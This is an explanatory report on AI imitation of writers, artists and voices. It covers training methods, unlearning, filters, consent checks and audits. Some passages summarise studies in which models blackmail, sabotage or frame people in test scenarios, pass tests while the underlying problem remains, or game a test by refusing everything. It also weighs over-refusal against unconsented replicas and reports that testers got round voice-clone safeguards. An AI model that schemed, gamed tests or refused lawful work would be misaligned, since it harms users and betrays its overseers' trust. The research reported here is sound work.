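| Refuses, and lectures the user on artists' livelihoods | 2 | −2 |
| Writes a close imitation and puts her name in the description | 1 | −3 |
| Writes a dry, tense chapter with other influences, and explains why in a sentence | 9 | +5 |

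In reinforcement learning, the update makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If *sᵢ* is the score of answer *i*, *s̄* is the average score and *η* is a small step size, a simple version changes the parameters *θ* by

*η* Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*) ∇ log *p*(answer *i* | prompt),

where the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which answer *i* becomes more probable. The third answer therefore gets the largest push. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer would discard the first two answers and train the model to predict the words of the third.

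The developer also needs contrasting prompts, such as one from a teacher who wants three sentences for a class or one from a ghostwriter whom the novelist has hired. Without them, the model might learn to respond warily whenever a prompt names a novelist. OpenAI lists this kind of problem among the reasons its models don't fully follow its rules: a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

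### Teaching the reasons for a rule

A model may learn more from answers that explain a rule than from answers that only follow it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

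The researchers then tried training on conversations in which the user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on cases that resemble the test can therefore be risky, because the model may pass the test while the underlying problem remains.

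The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In the final step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full process. In the thriller example, a rewritten answer might explain that readers could buy a near-copy instead of the novelist's next book. The model could also apply that reason to a songwriter or an illustrator.

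In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of written rules before fine-tuning them on example answers. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. The thriller answer might teach one model to protect living writers' income and another to protect its developer from lawsuits. The second model might help with a close imitation wherever the law seemed to allow it.

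Such lessons may not carry over reliably. Lindsey (2026) warned in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neither Lindsey nor Kutasov and colleagues studied imitation requests. A model that handles novels well after training might still help a manager build an agent called Nora from Nora Feld's chats.

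*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents devised training methods to improve models' scores on public tests for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked in longer conversations and on a test the agents had not trained against. A developer could try the same approach for imitation. The test would have to penalise needless refusals as well as unauthorised replicas, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

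### Removing an artist's style

If Brandt objects after a model is finished, its developer can attempt unlearning. An image model starts with random noise and repeatedly predicts which part of it to remove. Let *ε*(name) be its prediction when the prompt contains an artist's name, and *ε*(blank) its prediction for an empty prompt. The difference between them is roughly what the name adds. One common method trains the model to respond to the name with

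*ε*(blank) − *η*[*ε*(name) − *ε*(blank)],

where *η* here sets how strongly the method pushes the picture away from the style.

Tests on famous painters show that unlearning can work well, but the result depends on the measure. *ActErase* (2026) reports that before unlearning, a classifier's first guess was Van Gogh for 80% of the pictures made from prompts for his style. One unlearning method cut that to zero and barely changed scores for general picture quality. The same method cut first guesses of Picasso to zero, but Picasso remained among the classifier's top five guesses for 48% of the pictures, so a viewer might still notice the resemblance.

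Removing one style can also damage others. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tested ten styles, with 5,000 pictures for each, and found that a more adaptive way of unlearning did less damage to other styles and subjects while removing the target style at least as thoroughly. But the targets were broad styles such as Cubism and long-dead painters such as Monet. The test in *Unlearn in Context* (2026) is closer to Brandt's situation because it targets the style of a modern artist, Kelly McKernan. It also checks whether the model can still produce the styles of 24 others. Brandt's colleagues would want a similar check, because a model trained to unlearn how she draws foxes might also draw theirs badly.

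Whether the removal lasts depends on the method. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) tested four methods of removing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion, then trained the models further on up to 500 pictures of other things. The style returned after only one of the methods, and at its peak a classifier recognised it in 71% of that model's pictures.

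Aladawi and colleagues prevented this with about six more minutes of training. They repeated the unlearning but removed the part of each update that would have affected visually similar styles. Afterwards the peak was 29%, just below the 30% they counted as a return.

The experiment adapted models for an unrelated purpose, so it doesn't show what happens when someone fine-tunes a model on the artist's own pictures. One of the methods that lasted works mainly by breaking the link between the artist's name and the style. It leaves the model's visual knowledge in place, so a user who asked for "scratchy foxes under enormous moons" might still get something like Brandt's work.

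### Removing a voice

To remove the ten speakers' voices, Kim and colleagues trained the model to respond to recordings of them with the random voice it would have used with no recording. The output's similarity to the speakers fell from 0.708 to 0.169, close to the level for two unrelated people. Twenty-five listeners' average rating of the resemblance fell from 4.4 to 1.3 out of 5. The model cloned other people's voices only slightly less faithfully, with similarity falling from 0.649 to 0.631, but the voices it invented became somewhat less varied.

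The method did much worse on another speech model. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) found that it reduced similarity to the removed speakers only from 0.657 to 0.510, and lowered similarity to everyone else from 0.678 to 0.549. A simpler method from the same earlier study reduced similarity to 0.106 for the removed speakers, but also to 0.290 for everyone else, which would ruin a commercial cloning service.

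Lee and colleagues propose leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Their system keeps a voice sample from each person who has objected. When a user uploads a recording of one of these people, the system subtracts the part of the model's internal activity that distinguishes that person's voice from an average one. Other customers' clones are unaffected, and adding a person requires no training. But similarity for the removed speakers was still 0.477, so some of the voice probably remained.

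Longer lists cause another problem. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 1, 15 and 100 speakers. They could suppress up to 15 effectively, but when the list included several speakers, a model steered away from one sometimes sounded like another. If Lind and a rival narrator had both objected, a request for Lind's voice might produce something like the rival's.

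Kim and colleagues also tried to restore the removed voices. Further training on 15 minutes of audio from each speaker brought the similarity back up to 0.735, though the model then copied other people badly. One minute per speaker was not enough to bring the voices back. Removing a voice might therefore stop a scammer who has only a voicemail greeting, but anyone who owns one of Lind's audiobooks has hours of her speech to train on.

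### Filters on requests and outputs

A filter can check the request, the uploaded material or the finished output. Users can get around a filter on names, so the service also needs to compare uploads and outputs with protected voices or faces.

Every such comparison needs a cut-off. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested a filter that replaced the uploaded recording with someone else's if its similarity to any blocked speaker exceeded 0.86, the software's default. With 15 speakers blocked, the average similarity between a clone and the uploaded voice fell from 0.90 to 0.64 for blocked speakers. It also fell for permitted speakers, from 0.89 to 0.68, because the filter wrongly matched many of them to blocked speakers and replaced their recordings. A higher cut-off would replace fewer permitted voices but let more blocked ones through.

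Imitation is even harder to filter in prose. A filter set at Gupta and Ishihara's cut-off would have missed most of the prompted imitations they tested, while a looser one would have flagged text by other human reviewers.

### Checking consent outside the model

A model cannot verify consent from text alone, because an honest user and a liar can type the same words. OpenAI notes that its models can rely only on what they observe in the current interaction, and rarely know a user's full situation or what the user will do with the output. An uploaded contract does not solve this, since the model cannot contact the narrator to confirm that she signed it.

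Suppose that of every 100 people who upload a narrator's recordings, 30 have her permission. All 30 say they do, and so do 65 of the other 70. Only 32% of the 95 who claim permission have it, barely more than the 30% of all uploaders who do. Now suppose a live check passes 28 of the 30 with permission and only one of the 70 without it. Of the 29 people who pass, 97% have permission, which exceeds even the 90% threshold for the voice clone in the earlier example.

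A live reading test, like the one for Alania-2's professional clones, would be stronger if the sentence the speaker reads named the purpose, for example "I agree that Northgate Books may copy my voice for one history of lighthouses". The main weakness is that an impostor could have another company's clone of Lind read the sentence, so the service would also need to detect synthetic speech. It could also ask for a video call when the stakes are high.

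Kim and colleagues raise the concern that protecting one person's voice could restrict others who sound like her. A live check also helps with this, because a narrator who sounds like Lind can read the sentence herself and clone her own voice.

The service could check a registry of permissions to see which books Lind has approved. Her entry might list the publisher, title, language and end date, and she could withdraw permission for future recordings. The service would look up each job before passing it to the model and treat a job with no entry as not approved.

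Someone would have to confirm the identity of everyone who registers, or an impostor could grant permission in Lind's name. A registry of refusals, like the one Lee and colleagues' system uses, also requires people who don't want their voices copied to hand over a voice sample first.

### Two errors that pull against each other

A model or filter can wrongly refuse a lawful pastiche or wrongly allow a replica of someone who never agreed. Making it stricter usually means that it allows fewer of these replicas but refuses more lawful requests. The table below uses invented figures to compare three settings on 1,000 requests, of which 900 are lawful and 100 are for unconsented replicas. Each wrongful refusal counts as 1 unit of harm. The last three columns give the total harm if each replica allowed counts as 1, 20 or 50 units.

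| Setting | Lawful requests refused | Replicas allowed | Cost at 1 | Cost at 20 | Cost at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 9 (1%) | 40 (40%) | 49 | 809 | 2,009 |
| Middle | 45 (5%) | 10 (10%) | 55 | 245 | 545 |
| Strict | 270 (30%) | 2 (2%) | 272 | 310 | 370 |

A developer should use separate thresholds for prose and voices. The lenient setting works best when a mistake does little harm, as with a page of pastiche, but the strict setting is better when each replica is very harmful, as a convincing voice clone might be.

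The best setting also depends on how common abuse is. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests were for unconsented replicas, the loss at the highest penalty would be 307 units for the strict setting and about 100 for the middle one. The strict setting would refuse nearly 300 legitimate users to stop at most 10 bad requests.

Better evidence can reduce both errors. If a model with a consent check refused 18 lawful requests and allowed two replicas, the total would be 58, counting each refusal as 1 unit and each replica as 20. That is far below the total for any of the three settings. But consent checks work better for voices than for style.

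Developers may also notice needless refusals more easily than replicas the model should have refused to make. Users complain to the company about needless refusals, but a narrator may never discover that someone has cloned her voice. A company that adjusts its model mainly in response to user complaints will probably make it too lenient with replicas.

### Models that people can download

Safeguards on a hosted service do not apply to a model that people run on their own computers. The company's servers apply the filter, consent check and registry before or after the model runs, so someone who downloads the model's parameters can skip these steps. Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that the same is true of methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it generates speech. Lee and colleagues built their method on F5-TTS, an open-source model, so anyone with a copy could leave out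 the adjustment.

Refusal training and unlearning change the model's parameters, so they stay in place when the file is copied. But a user can retrain the model, and 15 minutes of audio might be enough to make it imitate Lind's voice. Kim and colleagues reply that the retrained model is no longer a general cloning system, and that an attacker with that much audio could train some other speech model anyway. Both points are true, but neither protects Lind from someone who wants to copy only her.

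A developer can make copying voices less convenient by making the model unlearn them before release, or by keeping the cloning component on its own servers and publishing the rest. The developer cannot recall copies of the model that people already have, but websites that host models can remove an adapter sold as "Hester Lind", and audiobook shops can ask for proof of consent before selling a recording, whichever model produced it.

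## How can imitation and consent be audited?

An auditor can check whether a model follows its own policy, whether an output matches a particular person, and whether that person agreed and received the right payment. Outsiders can test a model by using it and measure resemblance from published recordings, but the companies hold most of the records of consent and payment. A model might refuse every unauthorised request in a test even if its owner underpays the narrators who agreed.

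### Testing a model with paired requests

An auditor can test a policy by sending a model pairs of requests that differ in one fact. The pairs below assume a policy like the one recommended earlier for novels and voices.

| Fact that changes | Request | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Named or unnamed | A user pastes in three chapters by a living novelist and asks for a near-copy to sell, with or without giving her name | No |
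| Living or dead | A user wants to sell a close imitation of a novelist who is alive, or who died in 1890 | Yes |
| Consent shown or absent | A publisher asks for a narrator's voice, and the registry of permissions lists the book or does not | Yes |
| Consent merely claimed | A publisher with no registry entry types "she said yes", or types nothing | No |

Pairs of prompts that should get the same answer are as useful as pairs that should get different ones. If the model refuses to write a near-copy of a novelist's work but writes it once the user deletes the novelist's name, its refusal depends on the name rather than the imitation.

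An auditor can test whether a model treats living and dead authors differently by inventing a novelist, supplying sample chapters and changing only whether she is alive or dead in her biography. Comparing real authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Jane Austen, would also change the period, the language and how much of the author's work the model has memorised. The auditor can then check whether the results carry over to a smaller set of real authors.

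Graders should judge what the model produced, since it may decline to imitate someone and then do it anyway. They should not know which version of the request they are grading. Two people should grade a sample independently, and the auditor should compare how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance. If each flagged a random 10% of answers, they would still agree 82% of the time. The auditor should report needless refusals separately.

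Suppose the model's answers are stricter for the living novelist in 10 of 100 pairs, stricter for the dead one in 2, and equally strict in the other 88. If whether the novelist was alive made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur only about 4% of the time, so it probably affects the model's answers. But the policy required a stricter answer for the living novelist in all 100 pairs, so the model still fails badly.

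### How many requests are enough?

If a model receives 300 independent requests for unauthorised replicas and makes none, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that its true violation rate is below about 1%. A model with violation rate *p* would make no replicas in 300 trials with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a service that gets 10,000 such requests a month would still make about 100 replicas. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a violation.

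The trials have to be independent. Thirty requests, each reworded ten times, may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and finding no violations in 30 trials is consistent with a true violation rate of nearly 10%. Grading errors also affect the result. If graders miss a fifth of violations, finding none in 300 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 1.25%.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of request the auditor sent. It doesn't cover an impostor who keeps changing the wording until something works, because those requests aren't a random sample.

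### What product tests have found

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined six voice-cloning services in March 2025. It reported in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), the researchers had tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

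Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a specific phrase. NBC Miami reported that Consumer Reports easily got around Resemble's check, and that only Descript's was somewhat effective.

One successful clone shows that a service does not reliably verify consent, but not how often it stops impostors. The results are also 21 months old, and Lovo has since gone bankrupt.

Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes a newer test of Speechify by law students at UCLA. The students cloned the voices of a private individual and of a public figure who had not licensed his voice. They allege that Speechify now shows the speaker a script but does not check whether the recording matches it, and that users can skip this step. They also used Speechify's voices to read out scripts from known scams. In July 2026, the Federation asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)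 and state attorneys general to investigate, according to its announcement (Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

These are allegations from a group that wants regulators to act, but they illustrate a weakness of audits that only list safeguards. Speechify seems to have added the script after the 2025 test, and an auditor using a checklist would count that as an improvement whether or not it stopped anyone. An auditor could instead test whether the script check accepts an upload of the consenting speaker reading the right sentence, and rejects uploads of the same speaker reading a different sentence and of somebody else reading the right one.

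### How software scores a resemblance

Speaker verification software turns each recording into a vector, as the stylometric software described earlier does with a text. Engineers train it on recordings labelled by speaker so that vectors from the same person point in more similar directions than vectors from different people. The software usually compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which equals 1 minus the cosine distance and ranges from −1 to 1.

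Stylometric software learns in a similar way. Kim and Jurgens (2026) explain in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* that developers train it to represent texts as vectors, placing texts by one author close together and texts by different authors apart. The vectors work well for identifying authors, but it is hard to know which features of style they encode. An expert witness might be able to tell a court that two chapters are close in style, but not which habits they share.

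A score is hard to interpret without knowing which scores are typical for texts by the same person and for texts by different people. To set a cut-off for their study of imitated product reviews, Gupta and Ishihara tested six programs on 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same person and 2,144 pairs by different people. Given one random pair of each kind, the best program would judge the same-author pair closer about 96% of the time. The best cut-off ranged from a distance of 0.12 for one program to 0.40 for another. A distance of 0.2 would therefore count as a match in some programs and a mismatch in others.

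A stricter cut-off lowers the false-match rate, the share of pairs from different people that the software wrongly matches, but it also makes the software miss more genuine matches.

Companies can change a tool's cut-offs at any time. NPR (2024) tested a tool that estimates whether a clip is AI-generated, not whether it imitates a specific person, and found that its maker had changed the cut-offs without explaining why. Under the new cut-offs, the tool rated 32 of NPR's clips inconclusive and got five wrong.

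### Fifty chance matches

Suppose an auditor compares a company's generic voice with recordings of 50,000 professional speakers, at a false-match rate of 0.1%. Even if the voice copies nobody, the search will produce about 50 false matches (50,000 × 0.001). If one of the speakers was the source and also matched, the auditor would have about 51 names. Without other evidence, each would have about a 2% chance of being the right one. To expect fewer than one false match, the auditor would need a false-match rate below 0.002%.

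Comparing the voice with one person is much safer, as long as the auditor chose him for some reason other than how he sounds. If listeners suggested him because he sounds like the voice, they had in effect already searched their memories of every broadcaster they knew, so a high score partly reflects the resemblance they had noticed.

Collecting the 50,000 recordings could itself require consent. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit accusing Meta of violating Illinois's biometric privacy law by collecting Messenger users' voiceprints.

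### The forensic evidence in Greene v. Google

David Greene's case against Google relies partly on a comparison of this kind. His complaint, *David L. Greene v. Google LLC, and Alphabet Inc* (2026), cites a forensic company's "confidence rating of 53-60%" that Google used his voice to train the software behind NotebookLM. An exhibit lists similarity scores of 0.53, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.61 from four speaker verification programs, on a scale from −1 to 1. The company seems to have restated these scores as percentages, but they are not probabilities that Google used his voice.

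According to the complaint, a score above 50% on the company's scale is "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. But in the scanned exhibit, the company's own email appears to put the cut-off at 30%. As controls, the company also compared the AI voice with a few other NPR hosts. Most scored low, but A Martínez scored 0.35. Martínez's real voice scored 0.34 against Greene's, so a 30% cut-off would have matched two different men.

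Greene's scores are still clearly higher than any of the controls, which is evidence that the AI voice sounds more like him than like those colleagues. But the sample of hosts is far too small to estimate a false-match rate, especially among men with a similar accent and broadcasting style. The email also gives no score for two genuine recordings of Greene, so it is hard to tell how high a true match would score. That number varies a lot between programs. In the voice-removal experiment described earlier, two real recordings of the same person averaged 0.66, while another team's voice filter had a default cut-off of 0.86.

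The agreement between the four programs is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they all analysed the same voices and anything unusual about the recordings could have affected all four.

To turn a score into a probability, an expert needs to know how often it occurs among pairs of recordings from the same speaker and pairs from different speakers. Suppose 40% of same-speaker pairs score in Greene's range, but only 0.2% of different-speaker pairs do. The score is 200 times as likely if the speaker is the same, so the expert multiplies the prior odds by 200. If Greene was initially one of 1,000 equally plausible sources, the probability that he is the source becomes about 17%. If other evidence had already narrowed the candidates to ten, it would be 96%. The forensic company published no figures that would allow this calculation.

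The scores measure only resemblance, so even a very high one would not prove copying, although the company's chief executive concluded that Google had trained its model on Greene's voice. The same score could result if Google trained a model to copy his broadcasts, directed an actor to sound like him, hired an actor who naturally sounds like him, as its own account suggests, or ended up near his voice while trying to make a friendly radio host. Conversely, Google could have trained a general model on years of Greene's programmes without making it sound like him.

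Google's records could help distinguish these explanations. If the same program scored the AI voice at 0.85 against the actor's recordings and 0.57 against Greene's, that would strongly support Google's account of where the voice came from. The casting brief and the directions to the actor could show whether Google wanted someone who sounded like Greene, which would matter under *Midler* even if Google never used Greene's recordings.

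A fairer comparison would also include several hundred male American broadcasters, and the analyst would not know which one was suing. No court has tested the forensic analysis yet. The October ruling that Coats reported concerned only whether Greene had described a valid claim.

### Checking consent and payment

An audit of consent needs a signed record for each replica, stating who may use it, for which work, for what fee and until when. The service should also log who used the replica, for which job and how much speech they generated. Each finished file should carry a mark that identifies that job.

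Suppose Hester Lind let Northgate Books use her clone for one ten-hour history of lighthouses, in English, until the end of 2027, for $2,500. An auditor in 2028 finds these entries in the cloning service's log:

| Job | Hours generated | Consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse history, English | 13 | On file | $2,500 |
| Lighthouse history, Spanish | 12 | English only | None |
| Politician's memoir | 11 | None | None |
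| Lighthouse history, corrections in March 2028 | 0.5 | Expired | None |

An auditor who started with the log would find three jobs that Lind never approved. Starting with her contract, the auditor would find a matching payment and might stop there. Generating 13 hours for a ten-hour book is not suspicious, because producers often regenerate a passage several times.

The auditor should also check whether audiobooks already on sale appear in the log. If a recording in Lind's voice is missing, someone may have a copy of the clone on another system. The 2026 SAG-AFTRA contract already requires film producers to limit access to replicas, and an access log would help the union check that they do.

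A company could alter its log before handing it over. To make this harder, the software can store with each entry a hash, which is a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash. Changing an old entry would change every later hash, and a union that had kept a copy of last month's hash would notice. The hashes do not help with jobs the company never logged.

The mark on a finished file can be a signed label or a watermark hidden in the sound. Brookman recommends watermarks, along with a tool that detects audio made by a company's own products. He also wants companies to collect customers' payment card details so investigators can trace a fraudulent recording to a user. Converting the file can remove a label, and editing can damage a watermark, so a missing mark does not prove that a human read the book. A mark that survives shows which service made the recording, but not whether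 Lind agreed to it.

### Who can demand the records?

Consumer groups can test a service as customers, but they cannot make the company open its files. Lind can if her contract gives her the right to inspect them. In the EU, she could also ask for a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, including recordings of her voice.

A union has more power where it has a contract. SAG-AFTRA's video game agreement requires the company to report how it calculated an actor's pay, and American labour law generally requires employers to give a union the information it needs to enforce its contract. Neither requirement helps a freelance narrator whose publisher hasn't signed a union contract.

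Courts can order companies to disclose records, but usually only after a case survives the first attempts to dismiss it. If Google and Meta get the book narrators' suits dismissed, the narrators may never see a list of training recordings.

The FTC and state attorneys general can demand documents before they sue anyone. If they investigate Speechify, they could find out how many customers cloned someone's voice without permission, which the students could not learn from a few accounts.

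### What membership tests can show

A researcher without a company's training records can try a membership test, which looks for signs that a model trained on a particular work. A language model often predicts passages from its training data better than similar passages outside that data. The difference may be very small for a book that appeared once among millions. A famous novel may be easy to predict even if the model did not train on the novel itself, because so many reviews and essays quote it.

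A writer can prepare a fairer test in advance. She writes 20 versions of an odd sentence, publishes one at random in a story on her website and keeps the other 19 secret. If the model was not trained on the story, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the published version has the highest probability under the model. If she does this with five stories and the model was trained on none of them, the chance that the published version ranks first every time is 1 in 3.2 million. The test requires the model's word probabilities, which many companies do not release in full.

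A positive result is good evidence that the model trained on the story or a copy of it. It does not show who supplied the copy, whether the company had a licence, or how much the story affected the model's output. A negative result shows even less, because a model may reproduce little of what it trained on. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an expert could extract only short fragments of books that Meta had trained on.

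Voices are harder to test because, as the voice-removal experiment showed, a speech model can copy people it has never trained on. A convincing clone of Lind is therefore poor evidence that a company trained on her audiobooks, and she would probably need the company's list of training files to prove that it did.
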